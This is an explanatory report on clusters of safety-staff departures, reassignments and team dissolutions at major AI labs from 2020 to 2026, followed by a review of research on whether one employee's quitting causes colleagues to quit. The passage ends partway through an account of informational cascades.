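# When AI safety staff leave in clusters: why it happens, what it signals and what it costs a lab

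## What is a cluster of safety departures, and which have occurred?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety staff, whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the risks of those models. The term also covers the people who write a lab's safety reports and policies. Since 2020, safety staff have left in groups several times. One such group, made up of Dario and Daniela Amodei and nine other former OpenAI employees, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship*. More groups left OpenAI in 2024. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within about a week of each other in February 2026. A longer run of exits at several labs followed that summer and autumn.

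A departure cluster is several exits from one team or field of work within weeks or months, whatever their cause. Colleagues may have followed one another out, a reorganisation may have led each of them to leave independently, or the company may have fired them. Some clusters will also occur by chance, since a lab with a couple of hundred safety staff will lose several of them in some months even when nothing has gone wrong.

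### What safety staff do

OpenAI describes the safety work on a new model, before and after release, in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI companies report on how they manage risk. After the first, largest stage of training, staff align the model, which means training it further so that it behaves as people want. Others then red-team it, attacking it on purpose to find out what makes it misbehave. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, especially whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems, and how far it can act on its own. As safeguards, staff then build classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests or answers), watch how people use the released model and act against those who abuse it.

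When labs launch a model, they also publish reports on what they tested and what they found, which matter because outsiders have little other information. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, led this kind of transparency work on its safety team, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Policy staff write the rules behind the tests, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers the most dangerous capabilities.

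Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people worked on safety there. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a short news item from the trial, reports his breakdown by team. A safety systems team handled guardrails and evaluations, and a preparedness team handled the framework for severe risks. An alignment team helped train models, a model policy team wrote the "model spec" (the document on how models should behave), and other teams ran investigations.

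Those boundaries move often. In 2023, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), OpenAI stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced the division with three teams. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on aligning future systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of the company's large general-purpose models. Aleksander Madry, then head of Preparedness, told the US Senate that the team was particularly concerned with catastrophic risk.

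Work on present and future risks overlaps more than the team names suggest. Some staff work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) points out that some of the best methods for controlling today's models came from AGI safety researchers. Losing people who study a hypothetical future system can therefore also set back a lab's current products.

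### Safety capacity

Safety capacity is a lab's ability to find risks in its models, fix them and get a warning acted on. It depends on people, knowledge, resources and authority. Some of this knowledge is specific to one lab, such as which test results to trust or why an earlier safeguard failed. The main resource is computing power, because alignment experiments and evaluations require running large models many times. Authority means a bad test result can delay a launch.

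News coverage mostly counts people, because a resignation has a name and a date. But a safety team's computing power and authority can shrink while its headcount grows. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023, it pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Receiving such a share could easily matter more to a team's output than one or two hires, but a list of departures doesn't show whether the team got it. Authority is even harder to see. When OpenAI put safety and research under a single head in July 2026, critics objected that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, an objection that would apply even if every employee had stayed.

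Nor does plenty of one part make up for a lack of another. A well-staffed team without authority finds risks that nobody acts on.

### Four events under one headline

A word like "exodus" can cover four quite different events.

Workplace research classes resignations as voluntary turnover, meaning the employee chose to leave. The lab loses the person and their knowledge, but if the post remains, it can hire a replacement.

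A lab loses a person and their knowledge whether they resign or are dismissed. But the lab decides on a dismissal, so it is evidence about what managers wanted, and colleagues may take it as a warning. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 and told the press that they had mishandled sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported. The researchers dispute the company's account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

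Reassignment leaves the staff list unchanged. OpenAI moved two successive heads of Preparedness to other work, Madry in July 2024 and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela by April 2025, and announced neither move publicly, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Colleagues could still ask Madry questions, but he now spent his time and influence on other work.

The fourth event is the dissolution of a team whose members stay. The clearest case is OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that in February 2026 the company disbanded the team, transferred its seven employees and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the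 transfers. The company had lost no employees at that point, but it no longer had a team dedicated to promoting that aim.

When OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, several of these events happened to it at once, which shows why the distinctions matter for capacity. The team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after six years, saying that he could publish more freely and be more independent outside the industry. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. But he also told colleagues that people could still have a great deal of impact at OpenAI, so his exit was not simply a vote of no confidence.

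OpenAI then broke up the team. Its whole economic research group moved under the company's new chief economist, and the other members were to join existing teams. Brundage arranged to hand some projects to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was just setting up. Members could look for other jobs inside the company. Rosie Campbell found none that would let her do the work she wanted and left, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, which covered her testimony in the Musk trial. She told the jury that about half the team also left.

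The effects on capacity differ from person to person. When Brundage left, OpenAI lost six years of knowledge and an adviser whom executives and the board listened to. It lost very little with the economists, who kept their colleagues and their subject and got a new manager. OpenAI also retained the knowledge of the members who took jobs elsewhere in the company, but their time now went to their new teams' priorities. Campbell chose to leave, so her exit counts as voluntary turnover, yet she faced that choice only because the company had closed her team. A tally of resignations groups her with Brundage, although he resigned before the breakup and she resigned after it.

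The projects that went to Mission Alignment had a short stay, since OpenAI disbanded that team too, sixteen months later.

### Clusters at other labs

Most of the recorded clusters are from OpenAI. This may be partly because reporters watch it most closely, so clusters at the other large labs need to be searched for deliberately.

Google has had both resignations and large reassignments. Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reported in July 2026 that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had resigned over a Pentagon contract that he thought had too few safeguards. Two colleagues in AGI safety, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, followed in August and September. Both cited the pace of AI development, according to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. These three safety resignations within about three months meet the definition of a cluster, though Turner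 gave a different reason from the other two.

The reassignments at Google involved far more people. In early 2024 the company split its Responsible Innovation team of about 30 people in two and moved 90% of them to its trust and safety division. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* found no sign of layoffs, though the team's founder had left the role. In the summer of 2026 Google decided to move a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes worries that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Google's own earlier reasoning gives those worries some weight, because in April 2024 it had moved other responsibility staff into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as Google's *Building for our AI future*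 put it. If being closer to the models helped those staff, moving a team away from them presumably makes its work harder.

The only publicly known case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a contested dismissal. A former engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued in June 2026, claiming that the company had fired him illegally after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, The Information reported at the time. Neither case resembles the series of departures at OpenAI, but that is weak evidence that safety staff at xAI and Meta are content, because a lab with few safety staff will have few departures even if those staff are unhappy.

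### The record, 2020 to 2026

Some events are hard to classify. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denied on 18 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that both sides agree on the arrangement, in which senior staff in separate teams are each responsible for one subject, such as biological or cyber risk. They disagree about whether that still amounts to a team.

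Executive exits are also hard to interpret because companies seldom disclose whether the executive or the company wanted them. Joshua Achiam resigned from OpenAI four days before it was reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. Heidecke's exit followed a restructuring. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) includes both men in a wave of executive departures that one unnamed source considered an overdue removal of underperformers.

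People who leave over safety are not always safety staff. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon only as a researcher, and the xAI plaintiff was an engineer. The table includes both men.

| Date | Lab | What happened | Kind of event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | OpenAI | Eleven people leave and found Anthropic | Resignations | Gizmodo |
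| Nov 2023 | Meta | Company breaks up its Responsible AI team; most members move | Dissolution, members stay | The Information |
| Early 2024 | Google | Company splits its Responsible Innovation team of about 30 | Reassignment | *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, heads of Superalignment, quit; company dissolves the team | Resignations and dissolution | The Next Web |
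| To Aug 2024 | OpenAI | AGI safety staff fall from about 30 to about 16 | Mostly resignations | Goldman |
| July 2024 | OpenAI | Madry leaves the top job at Preparedness | Reassignment | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | Brundage quits; company dissolves AGI Readiness | Resignations, reassignment and dissolution | The Next Web |
| Nov 2024 | OpenAI | Lilian Weng, who led safety systems, leaves | Resignation | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
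| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | News emerges that Candela no longer heads Preparedness | Reassignment | *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Safety researchers quit publicly within about a week | Resignations | Barrett |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Company disbands Mission Alignment; seven people move | Dissolution, members stay | Platformer |
| June 2026 (lawsuit) | xAI | Former engineer sues over his firing | Dismissal, reason contested | Claims Journal |
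| July 2026 | OpenAI | Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, leave | Resignation (Achiam); others unclear | Axios, Gizmodo |
| July 2026 (reported) | Google DeepMind | Turner quits | Resignation | Kanchwala |
| July–Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Company divides the work of Preparedness by subject | Dissolution, disputed | The Next Web |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, leaves | Unclear | Axios |
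| Aug–Sept 2026 | Google | Company moves a 90-person responsibility team out of DeepMind | Reassignment | Blueprint for Free Speech |
| Aug–Sept 2026 | Google DeepMind | Engels and Chughtai quit | Resignations | Kanchwala |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Coxon quits | Resignation | SecurityWeek |
| Oct 2026 (reported) | OpenAI | Company fires Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni | Dismissals | CBS News, ABC News |
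| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Robinson quits | Resignation | Constantin |

By headcount the largest event here is Google's transfer of 90 people, which produced no famous resignation letter.

The table almost inevitably misses quiet exits, so a lab whose staff leave without a word would have a blank row. The 2024 figures exist only because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, counted his former colleagues and gave Goldman the result. He described "people sort of individually giving up", and people who leave that way tend not to issue statements.

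A list of departures also leaves out new hires. In February 2026, the month of the public resignations and the end of Mission Alignment, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, as The Next Web notes. Some safety work may also go to people no lab employs. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which outside evaluators assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

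A count of exits means little without the size of the team. Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 14 of 30 people left, or 47%. The same 14 would be 7% of the roughly 200 people Kolter counted. The two totals come from different years, and Kolter's includes guardrails and investigations as well as long-term research, so neither percentage is the true one. A fair comparison would also need the share of staff who leave in the ordinary course of things, which was high in 2026. Business Insider counted twelve executive departures at OpenAI that year by August, in every line of work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind was losing researchers of all kinds to rivals and start-ups.

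The dates need care because most of them mark when a departure was announced. Kokotajlo left OpenAI five months after its November 2023 board crisis, but he had begun to think about leaving before it. Engels announced his exit from Google DeepMind a few days after Coxon's resignation made the news, and press coverage grouped the two departures. But Engels wrote that he had left three weeks earlier, before Coxon's announcement.

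## Does one departure make others more likely?

When two colleagues resign within weeks of each other, the first resignation may have prompted the second. Turnover contagion means that one employee's leaving, or preparing to leave, makes a colleague more likely to leave. Nobody has yet measured it among AI safety staff, but researchers have looked for it in restaurants, banks and shops since the 1980s. Most found that quits cluster, but far fewer could tell whether one quit caused the next, because a bad manager or a better employer nearby can lead several people to leave independently.

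### Restaurants, clubs and bank branches

In an early study of fast-food restaurants, David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter mapped who communicated with whom and then recorded who quit. Their 1986 paper on what they called the snowball effect reports that quits clustered among people with similar positions in the communication network. *Network Perceptions and Turnover in Three Organizations* (2010), a later book chapter on three such restaurants, examines whether people who see each other in similar roles affect each other's decisions to leave. If they do, two shift leaders who seldom talk could still influence each other, since each would look to the other to judge what someone in that job should do.

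Their 1985 paper, however, found that among the people who stayed, those closest to the leavers became more satisfied and more committed afterwards, so a friend's exit doesn't necessarily make someone less happy in a job. Perhaps the friends who left had been the ones complaining, or perhaps people who stay look for reasons to justify staying.

Feeley and Barnett later compared three network explanations in *Predicting employee turnover from communication networks*. Besides similar positions, they considered social influence, where employees with more direct links to leavers are more likely to leave, and erosion, where people on the edge of the network are most likely to leave. Erosion could produce a series of departures without anyone copying a colleague.

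*Turnover Contagion*, a 2009 paper by Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, extended the research from a few restaurants to thousands of employees. It started from job embeddedness, which is how strongly people are held in a job by their fit with it, their personal ties and what they would lose by leaving. Someone whose work suits them, whose friends are on the team and whose family is settled in the town is highly embedded. The researchers expected people with weakly embedded colleagues to see and hear more job hunting, and so to quit more often themselves.

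Their first study covered 8,663 employees in 1,037 departments of an American company that ran about 200 golf courses, clubs and resorts. In the 18 months after a survey, 2,001 of them (23.1%) left by choice. Employees were less likely to quit if their department's average embeddedness score was higher (standardised coefficient −.19), even after the researchers allowed for each person's own embeddedness, job satisfaction, commitment, age, length of service and other factors.

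That number comes from a logistic regression, so it describes a change in the odds of quitting (the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying). In a department whose embeddedness is one standard deviation above average, which puts it in roughly the top sixth, the odds of quitting are about 17% lower than in an average department. If 23 in 100 people would leave the average department over 18 months, about 20 in 100 would leave the more embedded one. The difference is modest, and length of service (coefficient −.62) predicted quitting much better. But colleagues' embeddedness predicted a person's quitting at least as well as the person's own embeddedness did.

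The second study, at a bank in the American Midwest, was much smaller. It covered 234 employees in 45 branches, and 60 of them left over two years. This time the researchers also asked about job search, such as whether people had revised their résumés or gone to interviews in the past year. Each standard deviation increase in coworkers' average job search was associated with 1.8 times the odds of quitting (a coefficient of .59). At that rate, about 38 in 100 people would leave over two years in a branch one standard deviation above average, compared with about 26 in 100 in a typical branch. When the researchers added job search to the analysis, coworkers' embeddedness no longer predicted quitting significantly, which fits their idea that embeddedness works through the job hunting people see around them.

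The paper itself reports larger effects, with a rise of one standard deviation in coworkers' embeddedness cutting yearly turnover from 15.4% to 8.5% at the leisure company and from 12.9% to 4.2% at the bank. The smaller effects are safer to rely on, because the published coefficients don't produce such large drops. A coefficient of −.19 would lower the leisure company's turnover only to about 13%, and even the largest of the bank's coefficients would leave turnover there above 5%.

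A more basic limit is that Felps and colleagues measured how attached coworkers were to their jobs and, at the bank, whether they were looking for other jobs, but not whether they left. They also did not record what any employee had seen or heard. The closest evidence comes from 11 focus groups at the two companies, in which less embedded groups brought up more reasons for leaving. One bank employee told the others about a company that paid $9 or $10 an hour to start and refunded all tuition. Talk like this could plausibly spread the idea of leaving. But the same branch might also have had an unpleasant manager who made people want to leave, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not control for leadership quality or pay policies.

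Porter and Rigby (2021), in *The turnover contagion process*, reviewed 42 papers, 35 of them empirical. They separated direct evidence, in which coworkers' exits predict an employee's exit, from indirect evidence about coworkers' attitudes and behaviour. In their view, there is abundant evidence that turnover leads to more turnover, but they complain that researchers have used "contagion" for several related things without clearly defining it. They found no evidence that coworkers' absence or lateness predicts quitting, so general slackness in a team doesn't seem to be enough to make people leave.

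### Quits, dismissals and layoffs

*Who Is Leaving and Why?* (Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson, 2023) tracked actual exits at 1,620 shops of a large retailer over 22 months, using records on roughly a million employees. The records included the reason for each exit and how well the person had performed, according to UBC's account of the work, *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits*. The researchers treated each shop as a system and traced how each kind of exit changed the number of quits in the following months.

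On average, every hundred quits led to 23 more, every hundred dismissals led to 17 quits, and every hundred layoffs led to 220. The quits that followed resignations were spread over a fairly long time, while many of those that followed layoffs came soon after the announcement. Because each resignation led to well below one further quit on average, an ordinary quit in these shops did not start a self-sustaining chain.

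Layoffs had about thirteen times the effect of dismissals, although both are the employer's choice and leave the shop one worker short. A likely explanation is that people who work well have little reason to worry when a colleague is fired for poor work, whereas layoffs may make everyone wonder who is next. The comparison is imperfect, though, because companies tend to lay people off when business is bad, which is itself a reason to leave.

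People mostly followed colleagues out who performed at a similar level, whether strong or weak. Layoff announcements also affected strong performers more. Advisory Board (2023) reports that in the six months after an announcement, the attrition rate among the top 40% of performers rose by about a third, from about 1.5% to about 2%. This nearly closed the gap with the bottom 40%, whose rate rose by only 7%, from 2.01% to 2.15%.

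Averages also combine dismissals that can have opposite effects. According to Carrier Management (2023), Sajjadiani said that strong performers tend to stay longer after a company removes a disruptive or idle colleague. But if it fires a strong performer without a clear reason, other strong performers may decide their own jobs are insecure. The average effect of 0.17 is therefore a poor guide to cases in which colleagues respect the person dismissed and doubt the stated reason.

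Trevor and Nyberg (2008), in *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*, had already found the link between layoffs and quits at the company level. *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008), a blog post quoting the press release, gives figures from some 200 companies. Those that laid off 0.5% of their workforce had an average turnover rate of 13%, compared with 10.4% at companies that made no cuts. In a company of 1,000 people, that is 26 extra departures after five layoffs. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don’t Break Your Company*, the same research found that cutting 1% of staff was associated with 31% more voluntary turnover in the next year.

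Losing five colleagues can hardly have made work unbearable for a thousand people. Trevor and Nyberg found that staff were less committed to companies that had made cuts, which partly explained the rise in resignations. The rise was also smaller at companies whose personnel practices made staff feel that procedures were fair. Both results suggest that people were reacting to how the company had behaved, though they could also have been reacting to the trouble that led to the cuts.

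### When the manager leaves

*Is contagious turnover overrated?* (Stehlík, 2026) analyzes managers' exits separately from those of peers, using 2.7 million person-months of employment records (a person-month is one employee observed for one month). The model allows for a two-month notice period to distinguish the time when colleagues learn of a departure from the time when the person is gone. The table gives the change in an employee's risk of quitting.

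| Time since the resignation | After a direct manager resigns | After each peer resigns |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | +107% | +41% |
| Months 3–4 | +56% | +12% |
| Months 5–6 | +55% | About zero |

These are relative changes. If an employee had a 1% chance of quitting in a given month, the 41% rise would bring it to about 1.4% and the 107% rise to about 2.1%, so most people on the team would still stay.

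In the second month, one peer's exit raised the risk that others would leave more in a small team than in a large one. When the manager left, the risk rose about as much in a team of three as in a department of twenty. Stehlík interprets the peer effect as a brief social reaction and the manager effect as a longer failure of leadership, but warns that the manager and the team may have left for the same reason.

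The timing may also vary more than averages suggest. Jenna Pieper and colleagues studied 239 departures of general managers at an American retailer between 2012 and 2014. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's account of the study, *Understanding how employee turnover unfolds*, the full effect of such a departure may not appear at once. Quiet months after a leader leaves are therefore weak evidence that the team has settled.

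There is less evidence on highly paid staff. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (2025) found that finance professionals in Hong Kong were 23% more likely than the baseline to leave their jobs when more than 30% of their professional peers had left within six months. Stehlík found a larger increase after a single peer left, but the two studies define peers and periods differently, so a direct comparison would be unwise. The 2025 paper's model predicted exits best in 2010–2012, after the financial crisis, and worse by 2023–2024. The paper attributes this decline to shocks becoming less synchronised and departures less clustered. If so, some of what looks like contagion is a crisis affecting many people at once.

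### Why correlation misleads

In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described the general difficulty, which he called the reflection problem. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors could watch a person and their reflection move together and be unable to tell which was causing the other to move. Similarly, a researcher who sees an employee and the rest of the team quit at similar rates can't tell from those rates alone who is influencing whom.

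Manski distinguished three reasons why members of a group behave alike. They may respond to each other's behaviour, which in this case is contagion. They may respond to each other's characteristics, as when someone leaves because the team is full of inexperienced people. Or they may have something in common that affects each of them separately, such as a boss, a local labour market or a piece of bad news. A simple model puts all three into one equation:

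$$y_i = a + b\bar{y} + c\bar{x} + dx_i + u + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is employee *i*'s tendency to quit and $\bar{y}$ is the team's average tendency. The employee's own characteristics are $x_i$, and the team's average characteristics are $\bar{x}$. Shared circumstances are $u$, and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to the individual. Contagion is $b$. But averaging the equation over the whole team gives

$$\bar{y} = \frac{a + (c+d)\bar{x} + u}{1-b}$$

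A team's quit rate depends on its characteristics and its circumstances. A researcher who compares teams will therefore find that the team's quit rate, $\bar{y}$, predicts whether a given member quits, $y_i$, even when colleagues' departures have no effect on that member ($b = 0$). The researcher cannot estimate $b$ without some extra source of information.

An invented example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose that half of all teams have a good manager, under whom each person has a 10% chance of quitting in a year, and half have a bad one, under whom the chance is 30%. Nobody is influenced by what colleagues do. If someone quits, there is a 75% chance that their team has a bad manager, so a colleague on the same team has a 25% chance of quitting too. If that person stays, the colleague's chance is just under 19%. An employee whose colleague quit is therefore a third more likely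 to quit, even without contagion, which is not far from the 41% in Stehlík's data.

Stehlík adjusted for lasting differences between organisational units, regions and types of job. This would account for a manager who is always bad, but not for a team that has a bad month.

When one event pushes several people out independently, their departures can look like contagion. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (2025) describes a probable case at an employer with between 12,500 and 15,000 staff. The employer's resignation rate rose from 1.8% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2022, and the wave roughly coincided with the first return-to-office policy. People at one site could have copied each other, but copying doesn't explain well why the rate rose at every location the paper lists. The policy may not be the whole cause, since the labour market was also recovering from the pandemic.

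*Reputation, Exposure, and Exit* (2026), on company board turnover after #MeToo, models each director as weighing the benefits of staying against the costs, and resigning once the costs are higher. Public pressure raises the costs for all directors, especially at exposed firms, so several may resign in the same period without influencing one another. But the model also shows why it would be hard to separate a common cause from contagion. Directors are more likely to resign when they become more pessimistic about hidden problems at the firm, and a colleague's resignation could make them more pessimistic, so both could contribute to the same cluster.

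The example closest to an AI lab comes from *Labor Pains*, a study of high-tech start-ups. Turnover rose when leaders changed the firm's employment model, meaning their basic idea of how it should hire, manage and keep people. The exits were concentrated among the most senior employees, which suggested that an old guard had become disenchanted. These long-serving employees had joined one sort of company and now worked for another, so they would have had reason to leave even if none of their friends did.

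### An experiment on quitting together

Random assignment avoids the reflection problem, because people then have no shared boss and did not choose their colleagues. In *Quitting and Peer Effects at Work*, Rosaz, Slonim and Villeval (2015) had people in a laboratory repeatedly add four two-digit numbers and multiply the total by three. Everyone had to work for 15 minutes and could then stop at any point in the next hour. They received a fixed €10 plus a small amount for each correct answer.

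Some people worked alone. Others shared a room with one other person, under three sets of rules. In the first, a partition separated them and they could not speak, but each could see the other leave. In the second, each could also follow the other's score. In the third, they could see the scores and talk.

Under all three rules, people working in pairs stopped at more similar times than two people who had worked separately. Seeing the other person's score made little difference, but being able to talk had a large effect. People who could talk were more likely to stop at the same moment and less likely to stop as soon as the rules let them.

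This is good evidence that one person's leaving can affect when another leaves, but poor evidence about careers. Leaving a dull task after half an hour cost participants only a couple of euros, and they could learn nothing about their employer from a partner's exit. They also knew each other for little more than an hour.

### What happens when a colleague dies

The ideal test outside the laboratory would use exits that have nothing to do with the workplace. Stehlík proposes rerunning the analysis on people who retired or moved for a partner's job. If their colleagues also left more often, the case for contagion would be much stronger. Such exits are rare in one company's records, but a whole country's records include enough exits that are even more clearly unrelated to work.

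*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) used German social security data to study about 34,000 unexpected deaths of employees at firms with fewer than 30 staff. It excluded anyone who had been in hospital or off sick for a long period in the previous five years. The study matched each firm with a similar one where nobody had died that year, and compared what happened to the remaining workers in both. The two groups of firms had followed parallel trends before the deaths, so the deaths very probably caused the later differences.

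After a coworker died, the remaining workers became more likely to stay and less likely to be working at another firm in the following years. Their pay rose by about 0.6% in the first year. Over five years, the remaining workers at a firm together earned about €4,241 extra, or 13% of the deceased worker's annual earnings. The average firm had 14.5 employees, about the size of a research team, in *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, 2016), an earlier version of the study with a somewhat higher estimate of the pay effect.

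The economists' explanation is that experienced workers are hard to replace, so a firm that loses one values the others more and raises their pay to keep them. They estimate that replacing an experienced worker costs a firm between 65% and 278% of that person's annual salary. The raises went mainly to the people who could most easily take over the work, those in the same occupation as the person who had died.

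Jäger and colleagues also considered whether the death had made people want to leave, because working there had become sadder or the job had begun to seem dangerous, so that the firm had to raise pay to compensate. If that were the explanation, fewer people should have stayed, but more did. The results were similar for deaths at weekends, which are less likely to be related to the job.

Some people may still have left because of the loss. The study measures a net effect, in which the employer's efforts to keep people outweighed any wish to leave. Grief may also have drawn some teams closer. But a death, like a resignation, leaves colleagues with extra work, missing skills and an absent friend, and retention still rose. The result rules out, at least for small German firms, that a vacancy makes the remaining staff more likely to leave on average.

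So if resignations do spread, they probably spread through what colleagues learn from them, which they wouldn't learn from a sudden death. Someone who resigns has judged that leaving is better than staying, and colleagues may take that judgement seriously. They may also hear why the person left, where they are going and that the new employer is hiring. The reason for an exit seems to matter more than the vacancy, which also fits the differences among the retailer's quits, dismissals and layoffs.

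The vacancy itself could still lead to more departures. *Worker Runs*, by Hoffmann and Vladimirov, models a firm whose skilled workers are so hard to replace that losing some of them worsens its prospects, which gives the rest more reason to go. The name recalls a bank run, where withdrawals weaken the bank and so provoke more withdrawals. Jäger and colleagues also start from the fact that replacing people is costly, but they observe the opposite outcome. Both can be right, because a firm that loses one person out of fifteen can usually look after the others, whereas the prospects of one that loses five at once may be too poor to keep them. The German data cover only single deaths, so they provide little evidence about runs.

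### From shops and banks to safety teams

Several features of safety teams suggest that departures are more contagious there than in a shop. The teams can be small: OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven people when the company disbanded it. In Stehlík's data, a peer's exit raised the risk most in small teams, and Felps and colleagues suspected that their results were stronger at the bank because its staff worked in small, self-contained branches. Researchers on the same project also talk all day, and in the laboratory experiment, talking synchronised people's exits more than any other condition. Several of the people who have left AI labs since 2024 were team leaders, whose departures were associated with the largest and longest rise in quitting.

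Shared views and circumstances also make apparent contagion among safety staff harder to trust. Safety staff choose the field because of their views about AI, and a lab hires them partly for those views. When the lab signs a contract or changes a policy, they are likely to react alike and at about the same time, whether or not a colleague has left first. Many have also had outside offers in a market where rivals and start-ups compete for AI researchers of every kind. In Manski's terms, safety teams have unusually strong shared circumstances, so a study that only counted exits would exaggerate contagion more here than in a chain of shops.

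High pay might make it easier to follow a colleague out, because a well-paid researcher can resign first and look for work later, while a shop worker may be unable to afford a month without wages. But a lab can also spend far more than a small German firm to keep the people who remain. The death study can't show how such well-paid people would respond to raises, because its earnings data stop at the social security ceiling, which was €66,000 in 2011, and the average worker in it earned around €27,000. But it found that firms raised pay less, and hired more from outside, where the occupation was locally concentrated. San Francisco has many AI researchers, but perhaps only a few who could take over a particular line of safety work.

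The effect of a safety team's mission is the hardest part to infer from studies of ordinary workplaces, which have little like it. The focus groups at the leisure company and the bank talked about pay, benefits, less physical work and going back to school. A colleague who leaves for $10 an hour shows the others that they could earn more elsewhere. A safety researcher who leaves because the lab won't act on warnings gives colleagues a reason to doubt that their own work does any good, which could matter more to them than money. But someone who believes that the work prevents serious harm may feel less free to leave after a colleague does, since fewer people remain to do it. Studies of shops or banks can't show which reaction is more common.

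The retail average of 0.23 further quits for each quit is still a useful starting point. If it held at OpenAI in 2024, when about 14 of some 30 AGI safety staff left, contagion would account for two or three of the 14 departures. To explain most of them, contagion would have to be several times stronger among safety researchers than among shop workers. This is possible, since safety teams are small and their members talk constantly, but confirming it would require evidence from the labs themselves.

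A lab could check its own records to see whether safety staff leave more often after a colleague leaves for a reason unrelated to the lab, such as a partner's move abroad. Even OpenAI, with about 200 people working on safety, would probably have only a few such cases a year.

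## By what routes could exits spread through a safety team?

One resignation could lead to another in at least five ways. A colleague may compare themselves with the person who left, treat the exit as evidence about the lab, hear of a job through the leaver, take over the leaver's work, or lose a leader who protected the team. Any of these could start a cascade, a departure cluster in which earlier exits cause later ones. But each would leave different evidence. For example, people who follow a friend to a new job end up at the same employer, while people who leave because of extra work could go anywhere.

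### Comparison with a similar colleague

People often judge their position by comparing themselves with similar people, which psychologists call social comparison. Porter and Rigby use the idea to explain how signs that a coworker is about to leave can lead an employee to think about leaving too. A researcher may think their job is the best one available until a colleague with the same training and rank finds a better one.

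This would explain why people in Sajjadiani's retail study mostly quit after colleagues of similar ability did. When a low performer quit, high performers became slightly more likely to stay, according to Advisory Board.

If comparison were the main route, exits would spread between people of similar standing, such as two senior researchers, even if they weren't close. A junior analyst who was friends with one of them would be less affected. The leavers would go to different places, because this route doesn't require the first leaver to help anyone find a job.

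### Learning from a colleague's exit

A colleague who leaves may know something that others don't. Someone who attends launch meetings, for example, sees whether managers act on bad test results, so their resignation is evidence about whether managers do. Colleagues are sensible to take this evidence into account, but *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that people who each reason sensibly in this way can all make the same mistake.

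In this model, people choose between two options in turn. Each person has a private piece of evidence, which is right with probability $p$ (more than one half), and sees what everyone earlier chose but not their evidence. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence.

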